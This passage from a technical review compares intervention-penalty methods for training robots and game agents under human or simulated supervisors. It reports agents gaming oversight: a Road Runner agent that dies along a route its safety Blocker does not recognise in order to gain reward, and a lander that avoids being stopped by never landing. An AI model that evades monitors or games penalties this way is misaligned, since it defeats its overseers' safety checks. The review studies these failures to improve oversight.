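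The risk also depends on how long the agent keeps learning from the penalty. If the designer freezes the policy before deployment, the robot cannot discover new blind spots, though it keeps any habits it acquired in training. If training continues on data from deployed machines, even rare discoveries become likely over time. A robot that finds the hidden route by chance once in a thousand runs will probably miss it during 200 supervised training runs. A hundred such robots, each making fifty runs a day, would find it about five times a day, and each time the penalty would favour the hidden route.

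## Simulation experiments with artificial supervisors

An artificial supervisor can apply the same standards to an agent for millions of steps. Researchers can repeat the training with one setting changed and score the agent on the true task reward, including for behaviour that didn't trigger an intervention. The obvious experiment is to train two agents with the same supervisor, imitation loss and starting policy, and penalise takeovers for only one of them. Few studies do this, and most either change the penalty together with something else or hold it fixed and vary another part of the method.

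### Blocking and penalising in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues chose three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the coyote that chases the player. The agent could avoid each catastrophe by changing its action at the last moment, so the supervisor needed no skill at the game.

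For the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and set its threshold to favour blocking safe actions over missing catastrophic ones. The Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. In Pong, it replaced a blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, it removed the shot from the agent's action, and in Road Runner, the agent received the penalty and had to choose again.

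The main comparison was between an agent that was still blocked after the human's shift ended and one that received the same penalty for a catastrophe but was no longer blocked. The blocked agent caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it died at a rate of 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. The penalty-only agent caused few catastrophes but kept causing them in all three games. It also learned more slowly than the blocked agent and scored lower overall.

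Both of these agents received the penalty, so the difference between them measures the effect of blocking. Comparing the agent that had only the penalty with the agent without oversight gives a better indication of the penalty's own effect. The agent without oversight caused far more catastrophes, over ten thousand in each game. This comparison is imperfect because the penalised agent had spent its first hours under human protection. Saunders and colleagues did not run the remaining combination, blocking without a penalty, which would have shown what the penalty adds when a reliable filter is already in place. They plot averages with standard errors but do not state the number of runs.

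A penalty alone cannot reach zero catastrophes for two reasons. First, this kind of agent learns that an action is bad by trying it, or something similar, and receiving the penalty. In these experiments, the human's early blocking made some of those first attempts harmless. Second, the agent forgot what it had learned, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen in Pong, its new experience contains no examples of going there. Any update that improves another part of its play can then change the probability of the forbidden move, and nothing corrects the change until the agent makes that move again.

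To test this explanation, Saunders and colleagues took the blocked Pong agent and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. They switched learning on and off, and had the agent either sample its actions from its policy or always take the most probable action.

| How the agent chooses | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
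| At random, by its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate was higher when the random choice was switched off while the agent kept learning. This is possibly because an agent that chooses at random sometimes tries the forbidden move while its probability is still low and so gets an early reminder, while the other agent gets none until the move has become its preferred one. The probability of a catastrophic action in the ordinary agent's policy kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3.

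A larger penalty would not have solved this in Pong, where the deduction was already 46 points larger than the agent's best score. In Space Invaders the cause may be simpler, because reward clipping made the penalty too small to outweigh an episode's score.

Road Runner is a practical example of the hidden route from the previous section. If the agent dies at the right moment, the game repeats part of the first level, where the agent earns more than it would while still learning the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training images, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent received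 a penalty only for actions the Blocker recognised, so these deaths earned extra points without a penalty. The researchers then spent twenty minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The penalty also made it harder to train the Blocker. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned to expect no penalty. It therefore produced no examples of shooting the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that a human would have to watch for about 70 hours to collect enough. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right.

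The paper quantifies this effect by calculating the human's time as the time needed to judge one frame, multiplied by the number of frames watched per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 frames. Starting with such an agent would have required about 110 days of watching. A penalty that works early therefore leaves few catastrophes for training the Blocker, the supervisor's automatic replacement.

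### Learning from corrections or from their timing

Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with imitation methods of the DAgger family and reported the largest advantage where the supervisor's own policy was poor. Their simulated supervisor followed the value-based rule described earlier, so it could detect mistakes well even when it corrected them badly. The comparison supports RLIF for supervisors of this kind, but is weaker evidence for supervisors who also intervene at the wrong times. Because RLIF replaces imitation entirely with the penalty, the comparison also does not show what a penalty adds to a method that already imitates.

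*Q-OIL* includes a more recent comparison, on three simulated manipulation tasks from a benchmark called Robomimic. Its supervisor looks for stalled progress. It tends to step in when

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

that is, when the estimated value of the robot's situation has risen by less than δ over the last $k$ steps. The corrections come from a half-trained policy that completes the task in 50 to 70 per cent of attempts. The researchers trained several methods under this supervisor for 100,000 steps each, including RLIF and HG-DAgger, which only imitates the corrections. They repeated the training with several random seeds.

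Their own method did better than all of them, and it does nearly the opposite of an intervention penalty by adding a bonus $b$ to every step on which the supervisor is in control. With an ordinary value function this would be a mistake, because the bonus would flow back to the moves that provoked the takeover and teach the robot to provoke more. The program therefore keeps two value functions. One learns from the task reward alone. The other includes the bonus but takes its estimate of the future from the first:

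$$Q^{\text{bonus}}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + b\,i_t + \gamma\,Q^{\text{task}}(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))$$

where $i_t$ is 1 on steps under the supervisor's control and 0 otherwise. The correction gains value, and the bonus does not pass to the step before it.

The researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. With two value functions, the success rate stayed stable across this range, but when a single value function had to learn everything, performance fell as the bonus grew. In a toy version, an agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid with a noisy expert stepping in to help. With a single value function, the bonus spread to every cell the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

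An intervention penalty relies on the spreading that this method prevents, since the designer wants the moves before a takeover to lose value. The two ideas are therefore compatible, and one could penalise the agent's last move and reward the supervisor's first, but none of the methods in the comparison does both. RLIF's lower score doesn't show that penalising takeovers is wrong, because the winning method also had an imitation loss, which RLIF lacks.

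### The lander that stayed off the ground

Pronovost and colleagues compared RLIF with their own method, RIFT, in three standard simulated environments. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft fires its engines to land on a pad. In Half Cheetah and Bipedal Walker, a jointed figure has to run or walk forwards. Both methods gave the agent a penalty of 1 when the supervisor stepped in, and both started from the same prior policy, trained to copy demonstrations. Only RIFT also penalised the agent for departing from that prior. Because the takeover penalty was the same for both methods, the experiment measured the value of penalising departures from the prior.

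The supervisor was an optimal policy that the researchers had trained on the true reward. In the standard version it pressed an emergency stop whenever

$$Q^*\bigl(s,\pi^*(s)\bigr) - Q^*(s,a) > B$$

so the threshold $B$ is the largest shortfall it would tolerate in a single action. In Lunar Lander, the researchers used thresholds of 1, 3 and 5. They repeated most experiments five to ten times and scored the trained agents with the supervisor absent. A landing counted as a success if the episode earned at least 200 points.

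RLIF did well when the supervisor was strict and got worse as the intervention threshold rose, while RIFT improved on the prior across the range of thresholds. The gap between them was widest when the supervisor was lenient and the prior was good. In Half Cheetah, the RIFT agent ran faster than the RLIF agent, which bounced up and down and moved forwards slowly. This suggests that no single bounce was bad enough to exceed the threshold.

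The supervisor in these tests only stopped the episode, whereas RLIF normally works with a supervisor who takes over and keeps acting. A supervisor who took over and landed would have put landings into the agent's data. RLIF would have given no reward for them, but the agent would at least have learned that nobody intervenes when it is on the pad. The comparison may therefore put RLIF at some disadvantage.

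A supervisor using the optimal policy's rule can object in any state, because every state has better and worse actions. Pronovost and colleagues also wrote simpler rules that applied only in dangerous situations. They plotted the paths of expert landings, marked regions that the expert never entered, and had the supervisor stop the craft whenever it entered one. One rule concerned the speed of descent near the ground, and another concerned horizontal position or movement. The researchers also combined rules.

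Under the descent rule, both methods learned to avoid being stopped, so both would look successful if judged only by intervention rate. However, the RLIF agent avoided being stopped by keeping away from the ground, while the RIFT agent flew to the pad and landed. Different training runs of RLIF also ended in noticeably different behaviour, as the theory predicts.

Under the horizontal rules, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground because those rules never triggered an intervention for a hard landing. The prior evidently made the agent head for the pad but did not make every landing gentle.

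In a further test, the researchers moved the forbidden region so that it overlapped the expert's path and the supervisor would have stopped the expert too. The RIFT agents still landed, although earlier theory suggested that pushing an agent below the expert's intervention rate might drive it towards idling. They approached the pad more slowly than the expert or the prior, and circled round to try again if the first attempt failed. Neither manoeuvre occurred in the demonstrations. An over-strict supervisor therefore need not prevent an agent from completing the task, provided the agent has another reason to complete it.

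Another experiment checked whether RIFT's advantage came from the information in the prior. The researchers trained a prior from scratch on the intervention penalty alone, so it contained only task information that the interventions had supplied. This prior landed in nearly half of attempts, and applying RIFT to it barely changed that rate, however strict the supervisor was.

The same paper comes closest to varying the size of the penalty by itself. RIFT's objective weighs takeovers against departures from the prior, using the weight ω. Only the ratio matters, so dividing ω by ten is equivalent to multiplying the penalty alone by ten. When Pronovost and colleagues varied ω, they got near-optimal results over a range of one or two orders of magnitude, and results at least as good as RLIF's over a much wider range. The best ω was smaller when the supervisor was more informative, so a heavier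 penalty is suitable when the absence of takeovers gives more information about the task.

### Late, missed and mistaken interventions

The supervisor in the standard version of these experiments reacts at once and applies its own rule without error. Pronovost and colleagues weakened it in three ways. First, they delayed every intervention by a fixed number of steps. If an episode ended before the delay was over, the intervention fell on the episode's last step. The table gives the share of successful attempts afterwards, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for RLIF. The paper does not name the environment for these tests.

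| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 |

The intervals are too wide to rank the delays from 4 to 20 steps, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. Discounting cannot be the main cause, because with the discount factor of 0.99 used for Lunar Lander, a penalty 64 steps away still keeps about half its value. More likely, the penalty falls on a move unrelated to the mistake, and after such a long delay the agent has to work out which of dozens of moves caused it. The delay hardly affects RIFT because the prior already excludes most of the wrong answers.

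The second test made the supervisor miss mistakes. On each step where the rule called for an intervention, the program skipped the intervention with a fixed probability. The third test added false alarms. Because a false alarm stops the episode and hides what would have followed, the researchers expressed the frequency of false alarms as the chance of at least one in an otherwise successful episode. In a 200-step episode, for example, a 99 per cent chance corresponds to a false alarm on about 2.3 per cent of steps.

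| Probability of the error | RLIF, missed mistakes | RIFT, missed mistakes | RLIF, false alarms | RIFT, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 ± 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.58 ± 0.21 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 ± 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.47 ± 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 ± 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.38 ± 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 ± 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.59 ± 0.24 | 0.61 ± 0.17 |

If the supervisor misses each mistake with probability 0.99, the average penalty for a bad action falls from 1 to 0.01, so this test also roughly tests penalty size. RIFT still succeeded 95 per cent of the time with an average penalty a hundred times smaller, which fits the wide range of workable values for ω. RLIF fell from 0.66 to 0.20. When the penalty is the only reward, its size should matter only relative to the bonus for varied actions, so the fall may come from that bonus or from how rarely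 the agent received any signal.

False alarms harmed RIFT more than missed mistakes did, because they kept it from reaching the later parts of episodes. At the highest false-alarm rate, the two methods were indistinguishable, at 0.59 and 0.61. Pronovost and colleagues write that RIFT keeps a statistically significant advantage under extreme false alarms, but this is true only for rates up to 0.98, not for the highest rate. RLIF's results under false alarms show no reliable trend. Its performance had little room to fall, and the differences between its training runs were larger than any effect of the errors.

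### Driving simulators

Wu and colleagues tested PHIL in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, on the left turn without signals and on a congested highway. In the left turn, the agent worked the pedals while another program steered, and the surrounding cars never gave way. On the highway, the agent steered and another program controlled the speed.

A neural network learned to imitate a person driving in a simulator with a steering wheel, then replaced that person so that every training method received the same guidance. The network determined only how the supervisor drove after a takeover. The researchers set the conditions for taking over by hand and kept them the same in every run. Because the penalty depends entirely on when takeovers happen, these experiments tested it with a fixed rule in place of human judgement.

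Wu and colleagues trained each method five times per task, for up to 400 episodes, and measured its reward without the intervention penalty, so a method could not score well merely by provoking fewer takeovers. In the left-turn task, PHIL matched the best final reward of the other methods in fewer than 50 episodes, which they describe as an improvement in learning efficiency of over 700 per cent. In the highway task, it matched the best distance driven before a failure in 220 episodes, an improvement of over 120 per cent. The two percentages are based on different measures, and both are for the whole method, which combines the imitation loss, the prioritised replay of good corrections and the intervention penalty.

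The other methods build on one another, so the effects of some components can be separated. The first had no human guidance. The second, modelled on the Atari experiments, added takeovers and the penalty together. The third, modelled on the drone work of Wang and colleagues, added an imitation loss, and PHIL then added its replay scheme. The second method learned faster than the first, but either the takeovers or the penalty could have been responsible. The third learned faster than the second on both tasks, and this difference isolates the effect of the imitation loss because the two methods have the same penalty.

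In an appendix, Wu and colleagues remove PHIL's three components one at a time, including the penalty. They describe all three as effective and the replay scheme as crucial to the final performance. They show the penalty's contribution only as learning curves and give no number for its size or for the uncertainty across the five runs. This is direct evidence that the penalty helped in these two tasks, but it is not enough to say by how much.

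The gains look smaller in the tests after training than in the learning curves. Each trained policy drove 50 times in each task and in harder versions with noisy controls or more traffic. A successful left turn covers about 21 metres. PHIL averaged 21.28, the other two methods with a penalty averaged 20.37 and 20.87, and the simulated human averaged 20.70. On the ordinary highway, where a complete drive is about 80 metres, PHIL and the simulated human were nearly equal, at 80.15 and 80.11. In the highway version with changed traffic, the method modelled on the drone work averaged 78.39 metres against PHIL's 77.29, although Wu and colleagues say PHIL had the highest average distance throughout. The agent trained without guidance did about as well as the two older methods with a penalty, so for those methods, takeovers and penalties seem mainly to have sped up learning.

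Wu and colleagues also replaced a third of the supervisor's corrections with random actions. PHIL's performance held steady. Distance fell by 2.1 per cent for the method modelled on the drone work, which copies every correction equally, and rose by 3.6 per cent for the one modelled on the Atari work, which copies none. This agrees with the argument that the timing of a takeover remains useful when the correction is bad. But the takeovers still happened at the right moments, so the test doesn't show how well the penalty works when the supervisor misjudges when to step in.

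EGPO adds a further complication because its penalty keeps changing during training. An algorithm with no supervisor differs from EGPO in the agent's safety during training, the data it collects and the reward it receives, so comparing the two does not isolate the penalty's effect. To isolate it, one would compare EGPO with a version that keeps the same expert but holds the penalty's multiplier at zero.

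### Switching the penalty off

An automatic safety filter makes that kind of control easy, because it replaces any action that its rule classes as unsafe, whether or not the training program subtracts a penalty. A researcher can train one agent with λ at zero and another with λ above zero, using the same random seeds, and then test both with and without the filter. The test without the filter is essential because the weakness of Wang and colleagues' drone showed only once its supervisor was removed.

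If an intervention ends the episode, the agent loses any future reward, so it still has an incentive to avoid the filter even when the penalty weight λ is zero. Comparing training with and without the penalty could then show almost no difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that penalties have no effect.

Runs without a penalty can also expose faults in the learning program. When Pronovost and colleagues trained an agent with RIFT's algorithm and no penalty, it should have kept behaving like its prior, but in Half Cheetah its performance collapsed. The standard software represents the choice of an action as a bell curve squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, which piles up probability at the two ends. The agent was trying to take actions that were likely under the prior and appears to have drifted towards those extremes, although the prior took moderate actions when tested. The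 collapse disappeared when Pronovost and colleagues replaced the squeezed curve with a narrow one centred on the action the prior would actually take. Without the control run, they might have attributed the collapse to the penalty.

The true number of unsafe outcomes has to come from the simulator, because the filter makes mistakes. In Road Runner, the first Blocker let through some deaths, which a count of the filter's activations would not include.

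### How far the rules resemble people

Most simulated supervisors judge each action by itself, as the threshold $B$ does. *Q-OIL* tested such a rule on held-out data against the interventions of the eight people mentioned earlier. In the table, *precision* is the share of the rule's interventions that coincided with a person's, and *recall* is the share of the people's interventions that the rule predicted.

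| Rule for intervening | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people do | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| When the action is much worse than the best one | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| When progress has stalled | 0.175 | 0.606 |

The rule based on bad actions finds nearly half of the moments when people stepped in, but about 89 per cent of its interventions fall where people let the robot continue. Even the progress rule is wrong more than four times out of five. These figures count an intervention as correct only if it falls on the exact step, and a rule can be useful without meeting that demanding standard. The researchers ranked six learning methods by their success under the progress rule and got the same order as with four people supervising two simulated tasks. The other two rules matched the results with people less closely. Six methods and two tasks are a small basis for trusting any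 simulated supervisor, but the result suggests that the choice of rule can change which method appears best.

It also affects how to read the comparison between RLIF and RIFT. The threshold tests used the kind of supervisor that predicted people's timing poorly. The lander's descent rule isn't based on the value of single actions, so the lander results don't depend on the same assumption. However, no person supervised those flights either.

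Random errors also simulate inattention poorly. Suppose a mistake lasts 50 steps and the supervisor misses each step independently with probability 0.9. The chance of missing all 50 is only about half a per cent, so the supervisor catches almost every mistake, though a little late. A person who looks at a phone 90 per cent of the time, in long stretches, misses most of them entirely. The average share of missed steps is the same in both cases, but the penalty behaves very differently. The results showing that RIFT is robust to missed mistakes apply only to the first kind of supervisor.

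The programs also had no memory of the agent's earlier performance. A person may check a robot less often after watching it work without trouble for an hour, or step in too early for the rest of the day after seeing it break something. People get tired, and their standards drift as they get used to how a machine behaves, so the number of interventions can fall without any change in the agent.

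## Experiments with human supervisors and physical machines

Robot time and supervisors' time are expensive, so experiments with real supervisors are small and seldom include a robot trained without the penalty. Iavorskaia and colleagues did include one, on the easier of their two peg-insertion tasks, and their comparison is the clearest evidence available of what an intervention penalty adds on a physical machine.

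### The penalty switched off on a robot arm

The arm learns only small corrections to a base policy, which imitates 20 demonstrations and stays fixed. In the easy task, the gripper's starting position varies and the peg sits at an angle of up to 15 degrees. Without corrections, the base policy succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts.

The researchers trained the complete method, then repeated the training without the penalty and again without the imitation loss. They also tested a "naive" version with neither.

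| Penalty | Imitation loss | Final success | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 8 minutes |
| No | Yes | 92% | 30 minutes, still not converged |
| Yes | No | 20% | 30 minutes, still not converged |
| No | No | 24% | 20-minute budget |

The naive version also lacked a setting that makes the corrections start at zero. This probably had little effect on its final score, because when the researchers removed only this setting from the complete method, success still reached 100 per cent, although training took 16 minutes instead of 8.

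With the imitation loss, the penalty made training much faster and the result slightly better. Without the imitation loss, the penalty made no visible difference, and training left the arm worse than the base policy it started from. A likely explanation is that a takeover indicates that the arm's last few moves were bad but not which of the many alternatives would have been good, whereas the operator's correction demonstrates one that works. Once imitation has brought the arm close to good behaviour, it only has to choose between a few similar movements, and a small penalty can be enough to decide between them.

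The researchers ran each training experiment three times and tested the policy at fixed intervals from the same 50 starting positions. At each test, the three repetitions differed by at most 4 percentage points. The gap between 92 and 100 per cent is therefore probably real, but it amounts to only four failures in fifty attempts. The difference in training time is more impressive.

The paper reports the intervention ratio (the share of time under human control) only as curves. With the complete method, the ratio approached zero as the policy converged. Without the penalty, the operator had to keep helping throughout training, and without the imitation loss, the ratio stayed high for most of training. These curves are not independent of the success rates, because the operator was told to step in when the arm seemed likely to fail, so an arm that failed more often would get more help.

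Successful peg insertions took 6.4 seconds on average under the base policy and 2.7 seconds after training with the penalty. This suggests that the arm did not reduce interventions by becoming more cautious.

The researchers tested only one easy task in one laboratory, choosing that task to keep the robot time manageable, and did not vary the size of the penalty. All the operators followed the same rule for stepping in, but the researchers do not report hiding from them which version was running. An operator who expected the version without the penalty to struggle might have taken over sooner, raising that version's intervention ratio.

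### A robot trained on the penalty alone

The result for the penalty without imitation seems to conflict with RLIF, which uses neither an imitation loss nor a task reward. Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on two tasks with a robot arm and a human operator. In one, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. In the other, it had to hook a folded cloth and pull it open, for which a reward would be hard to write. The policy selected ten movements a second from camera images, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse.

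Training began with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets, the arm inserted the peg in all 20 test attempts. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 attempts. These figures are rough because there were so few attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 86 per cent would succeed 20 times in a row about one time in twenty.

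The arm did not learn to idle, although idling would have earned it a perfect score if nobody objected. Luo and colleagues' operator probably prevented this by stepping in when the policy "appears to be performing suboptimally". That standard covers idling, and an idle arm is easy to spot in a five-second attempt. Iavorskaia and colleagues' operators intervened to prevent failure, damage or a departure from which the arm could not recover. By Pronovost and colleagues' measure, a supervisor who also objects to slow or pointless movement is more informative. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the learning algorithm and the size of the penalty relative to other rewards, so the operators' standards can only be part of the explanation.

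Zhang and colleagues had less success with RLIF. Although they also gave it a task reward, it performed poorly on a physical robot that had to plug in a USB connector. They suggest that takeovers were late or inaccurate because the view was obstructed and the task required precision. On the simulated cabinet task, where the original version of RLIF deteriorated after a promising start, their rules allowed the operator only five takeovers per attempt. After the fifth, an idle robot incurred no further penalty, which may have worsened the results.

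### How consistently people step in

In Zhang and colleagues' video test, more than half of the operators' marks differed by over ten frames (a third of a second). For the less consistent operator, 39 per cent of the marks differed by 20 to 50 frames. The recordings covered 52 tasks, so the inconsistency was not limited to one difficult scene.

The peg-insertion arm makes seven moves a second, and the penalty is spread over three of them. A shift of a third of a second therefore displaces the penalty by two or three moves, which may be enough to miss the mistake. A shift of 20 to 50 frames displaces it by five to twelve moves. If the arm tilts the peg at move 30 and the operator reacts at move 38, the penalty applies to moves 35, 36 and 37, when the arm may have been holding still or even straightening up.

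With enough data, the value function passes much of the misplaced penalty back to the real mistake. But twenty minutes of training on a physical robot may include only a few dozen takeovers, probably too few for such errors to average out.

Luo and colleagues measured in simulation how much the timing of takeovers matters by replacing well-timed takeovers with random ones, using the same supervising programs. On a task in which a robotic hand turns a pen, the average score dropped from 78 to 35, where 100 is expert performance. For a hopping robot, it dropped only from 109 to 91. The hopping scores evidently depended a lot on the other data in the store, such as the initial demonstrations and the supervisor's own movements, and fairly little on the timing of the penalty.

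People react late when supervising live, as well as when watching a recording. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had human experts supervise a car in a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. The expert failed to react in time multiple times. In other cases, the expert saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover, or took over when a crash was already unavoidable.

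Supervisors also adjust to how competent the agent seems. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give an example from a driving simulator. The human intervened when a novice agent was driving and the car in front made a sudden turn. Later, when a proficient agent approached a curve, the human judged that it could cope and did not intervene. This is only one example, but Zhu and colleagues assume the same pattern, and in their experiments they ask the expert to tolerate longer delays as the policy improves.

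With an intervention penalty, the same move in the same situation can therefore be penalised early in training but not later. Some of this change is justified, because a skilled agent is more likely to recover from a small wobble. But the supervisor may also come to trust the agent in situations where it has not improved, and the intervention count would then fall there too.

### Learning a range of outcomes

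GAINS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, addresses inconsistent timing by changing how the program estimates value. If an operator sometimes tolerates a risky push and sometimes stops it, the same action leads to quite different total rewards. An ordinary value function stores only the average of these totals, whereas GAINS stores 25 *quantiles* in each of two neural networks, which together describe how the totals are spread from worst to best.

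To update these estimates, the program pools the quantiles that both networks predict for the next step, sorts them and discards the largest few. It then discounts the rest, adds the reward just received, and moves its current estimates towards the result. Discarding the largest values counteracts overestimation, which Zhang and colleagues believe is partly why their physical robots kept returning to bad positions even after repeated corrections. The robot chooses between candidate actions by their worse outcomes, so it prefers actions that even an impatient operator would tolerate.

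This handles variation in the operator's reaction time better than a constant delay. If an operator always reacts exactly one second late, outcomes vary little, but the penalty still falls on the wrong step. GAINS does not try to estimate the delay or move the penalty to an earlier step.

In the simulated experiments, human operators decided when to intervene, and previously trained programs carried out the corrections. This let humans determine the timing of interventions while giving every method corrections of the same quality. The researchers trained each method three times per task and tested its policy in 100 attempts without help.

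The methods differed most on the longest task, in which a robot pushes three boxes into position. GAINS succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts, reportedly 44 per cent above RLIF and 67 per cent above HIL-SERL, a system that learns from corrections without an intervention penalty. If these are percentage points, RLIF succeeded about half the time and HIL-SERL about 27 per cent. On the two simplest tasks, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, a method that relies mainly on copying good actions did as well as GAINS. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the programs' corrections were reliable on these tasks, so copying them was enough.

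GAINS and RLIF used the same penalty, so comparing them is little help in judging whether penalties work. That comparison measures the benefit of GAINS's richer value estimates and cautious choice of actions. The gap between RLIF and HIL-SERL is more relevant. Both ran on the same underlying system, with the same store for corrections and the same image encoder, and a major difference was that RLIF learned from the timing of takeovers. The gap therefore suggests the penalty helped on this task. But the researchers had adapted the methods for their own comparison, and they did not test GAINS without the penalty.

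They did remove other components. When the robot sampled its actions in the ordinary way instead of favouring those whose worst outcomes were least bad, success in the box task fell by 13.4 per cent and each run had 28 more safety violations on average. Too much caution can also reduce success. In the cube task, a version that considered only the worst tenth of outcomes had a success rate 10 per cent lower after 4,000 training steps than one that considered the worst 70 per cent.

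The researchers also disturbed the trained robots, for instance by adding noise to several consecutive actions or pulling the gripper away from the cabinet handle. Robots trained with GAINS recovered and completed the task in 80.3 per cent of these tests on average, 43 per cent more than those trained with HIL-SERL. This is evidence against the worry that a penalised robot learns only to avoid difficult situations and cannot recover from them, as happened with Wang and colleagues' drone.

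On two physical tasks, picking up a spoon and plugging in the USB connector, GAINS exceeded 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes and worked faster than the human demonstrations. The researchers calculated these rates from the latest ten training attempts and counted every attempt with a takeover as a failure. This prevents the human's help from inflating the score, but it also makes the score depend on how readily the operator takes over. If an operator needlessly interrupts one attempt in ten early in training and none later, measured success rises by about ten percentage points even if the robot hasn't improved.

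### What to do about late takeovers

Zhu and colleagues deal with lateness more directly, by asking the expert how late each takeover was. The expert answers on a scale from 1, for a takeover after a minor slip, to 4, for a takeover that came too late to prevent a crash. The program looks at the 30 steps before the takeover and learns a cost for each combination of state and action. It does this by comparing pairs of driving segments. A segment that provoked a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided that the person supervising the uneventful segment was at least as attentive. If the learned costs of two segments add up to $C_1$ and $C_2$, the program takes the probability that the first one is worse to be

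$$P = \frac{e^{C_1}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}}$$

and adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons. With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the probability is 0.88. Over many comparisons, moves that appear mostly in segments ending in a takeover become expensive, and harmless moves that happened to be nearby do not. The policy then learns to copy the expert where the expert drove and to keep the cost low everywhere else. This is a training loss instead of a deduction from a reward, but it uses the same information as an intervention penalty.

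They compared this method, LfDI, with four others, of which HG-DAgger and EIL are the most relevant here. HG-DAgger copies the expert's corrections and ignores the moves before them. EIL, an earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, labels the moves shortly before a takeover as bad and the moves well before it as good. In the table, "failed" is the share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road, or on the wrong side of the road.

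| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failed | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failed | Left turn: completed | Left turn: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

On the highway, LfDI drove slightly more slowly than HG-DAgger but nearly twice as far. At the unprotected left turn, the methods performed similarly, partly because crashed cars often blocked the junction. EIL did worst on the highway because when the supervisor takes over late, EIL labels the real mistake as good. Zhu and colleagues also tried labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, but that performed poorly too.

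These results suggest a risk in penalising a fixed number of steps. A deduction from the last three moves leaves all earlier moves unpenalised, which is a milder form of EIL's assumption, although a value function can carry some of the penalty back to them. LfDI avoids the assumption but needs more from the supervisor, who rated each of over 2,200 takeovers in the highway experiment. Replacing the expert's ratings with the delay the program had asked the expert to aim for reduced the distance from 928 to 706.

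Late takeovers also harm imitation. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid and an automatic expert, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with different delays. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. So late human intervention is not by itself a reason to prefer corrections to penalties. In Pronovost and colleagues' simulations, even long delays did little damage to a penalised agent that stayed close to a reasonable prior policy.

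Another option is to help the supervisor act sooner. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that shows the human on screen where the agent is about to go, and the human takes over if the predicted path ends in a crash. The program also assumes that the human's correction would be better than the agent's action at each of the next few predicted positions. The correction may be wrong for positions too far ahead, so the designer has to choose how many to include.

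### Cars and mobile robots

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a safety driver supervised a car as it learned. Each takeover ended the episode, which acts as a penalty even without a deduction. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every second of progress on a 60-second stretch of road. If the driver takes over after 10 seconds, the car loses 50 points. If the driver takes over after 55 seconds, it loses only 5, though the second mistake may be just as dangerous. The designer doesn't have to choose λ, but the size of the penalty depends on how much road was left.

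*LaND* (2020), by Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, separates predicting takeovers from choosing actions. As Luo and colleagues summarise it, a model learns to predict the states in which a person will halt the robot, and the robot then avoids those states. Such a model can learn from ordinary logs of where people stopped the robot. A designer could also adjust how strongly the robot avoids a predicted stop without retraining the model, which is harder with a penalty built into the value function. The model still predicts only where people intervene, however, so it classes hazards that people overlook as safe.

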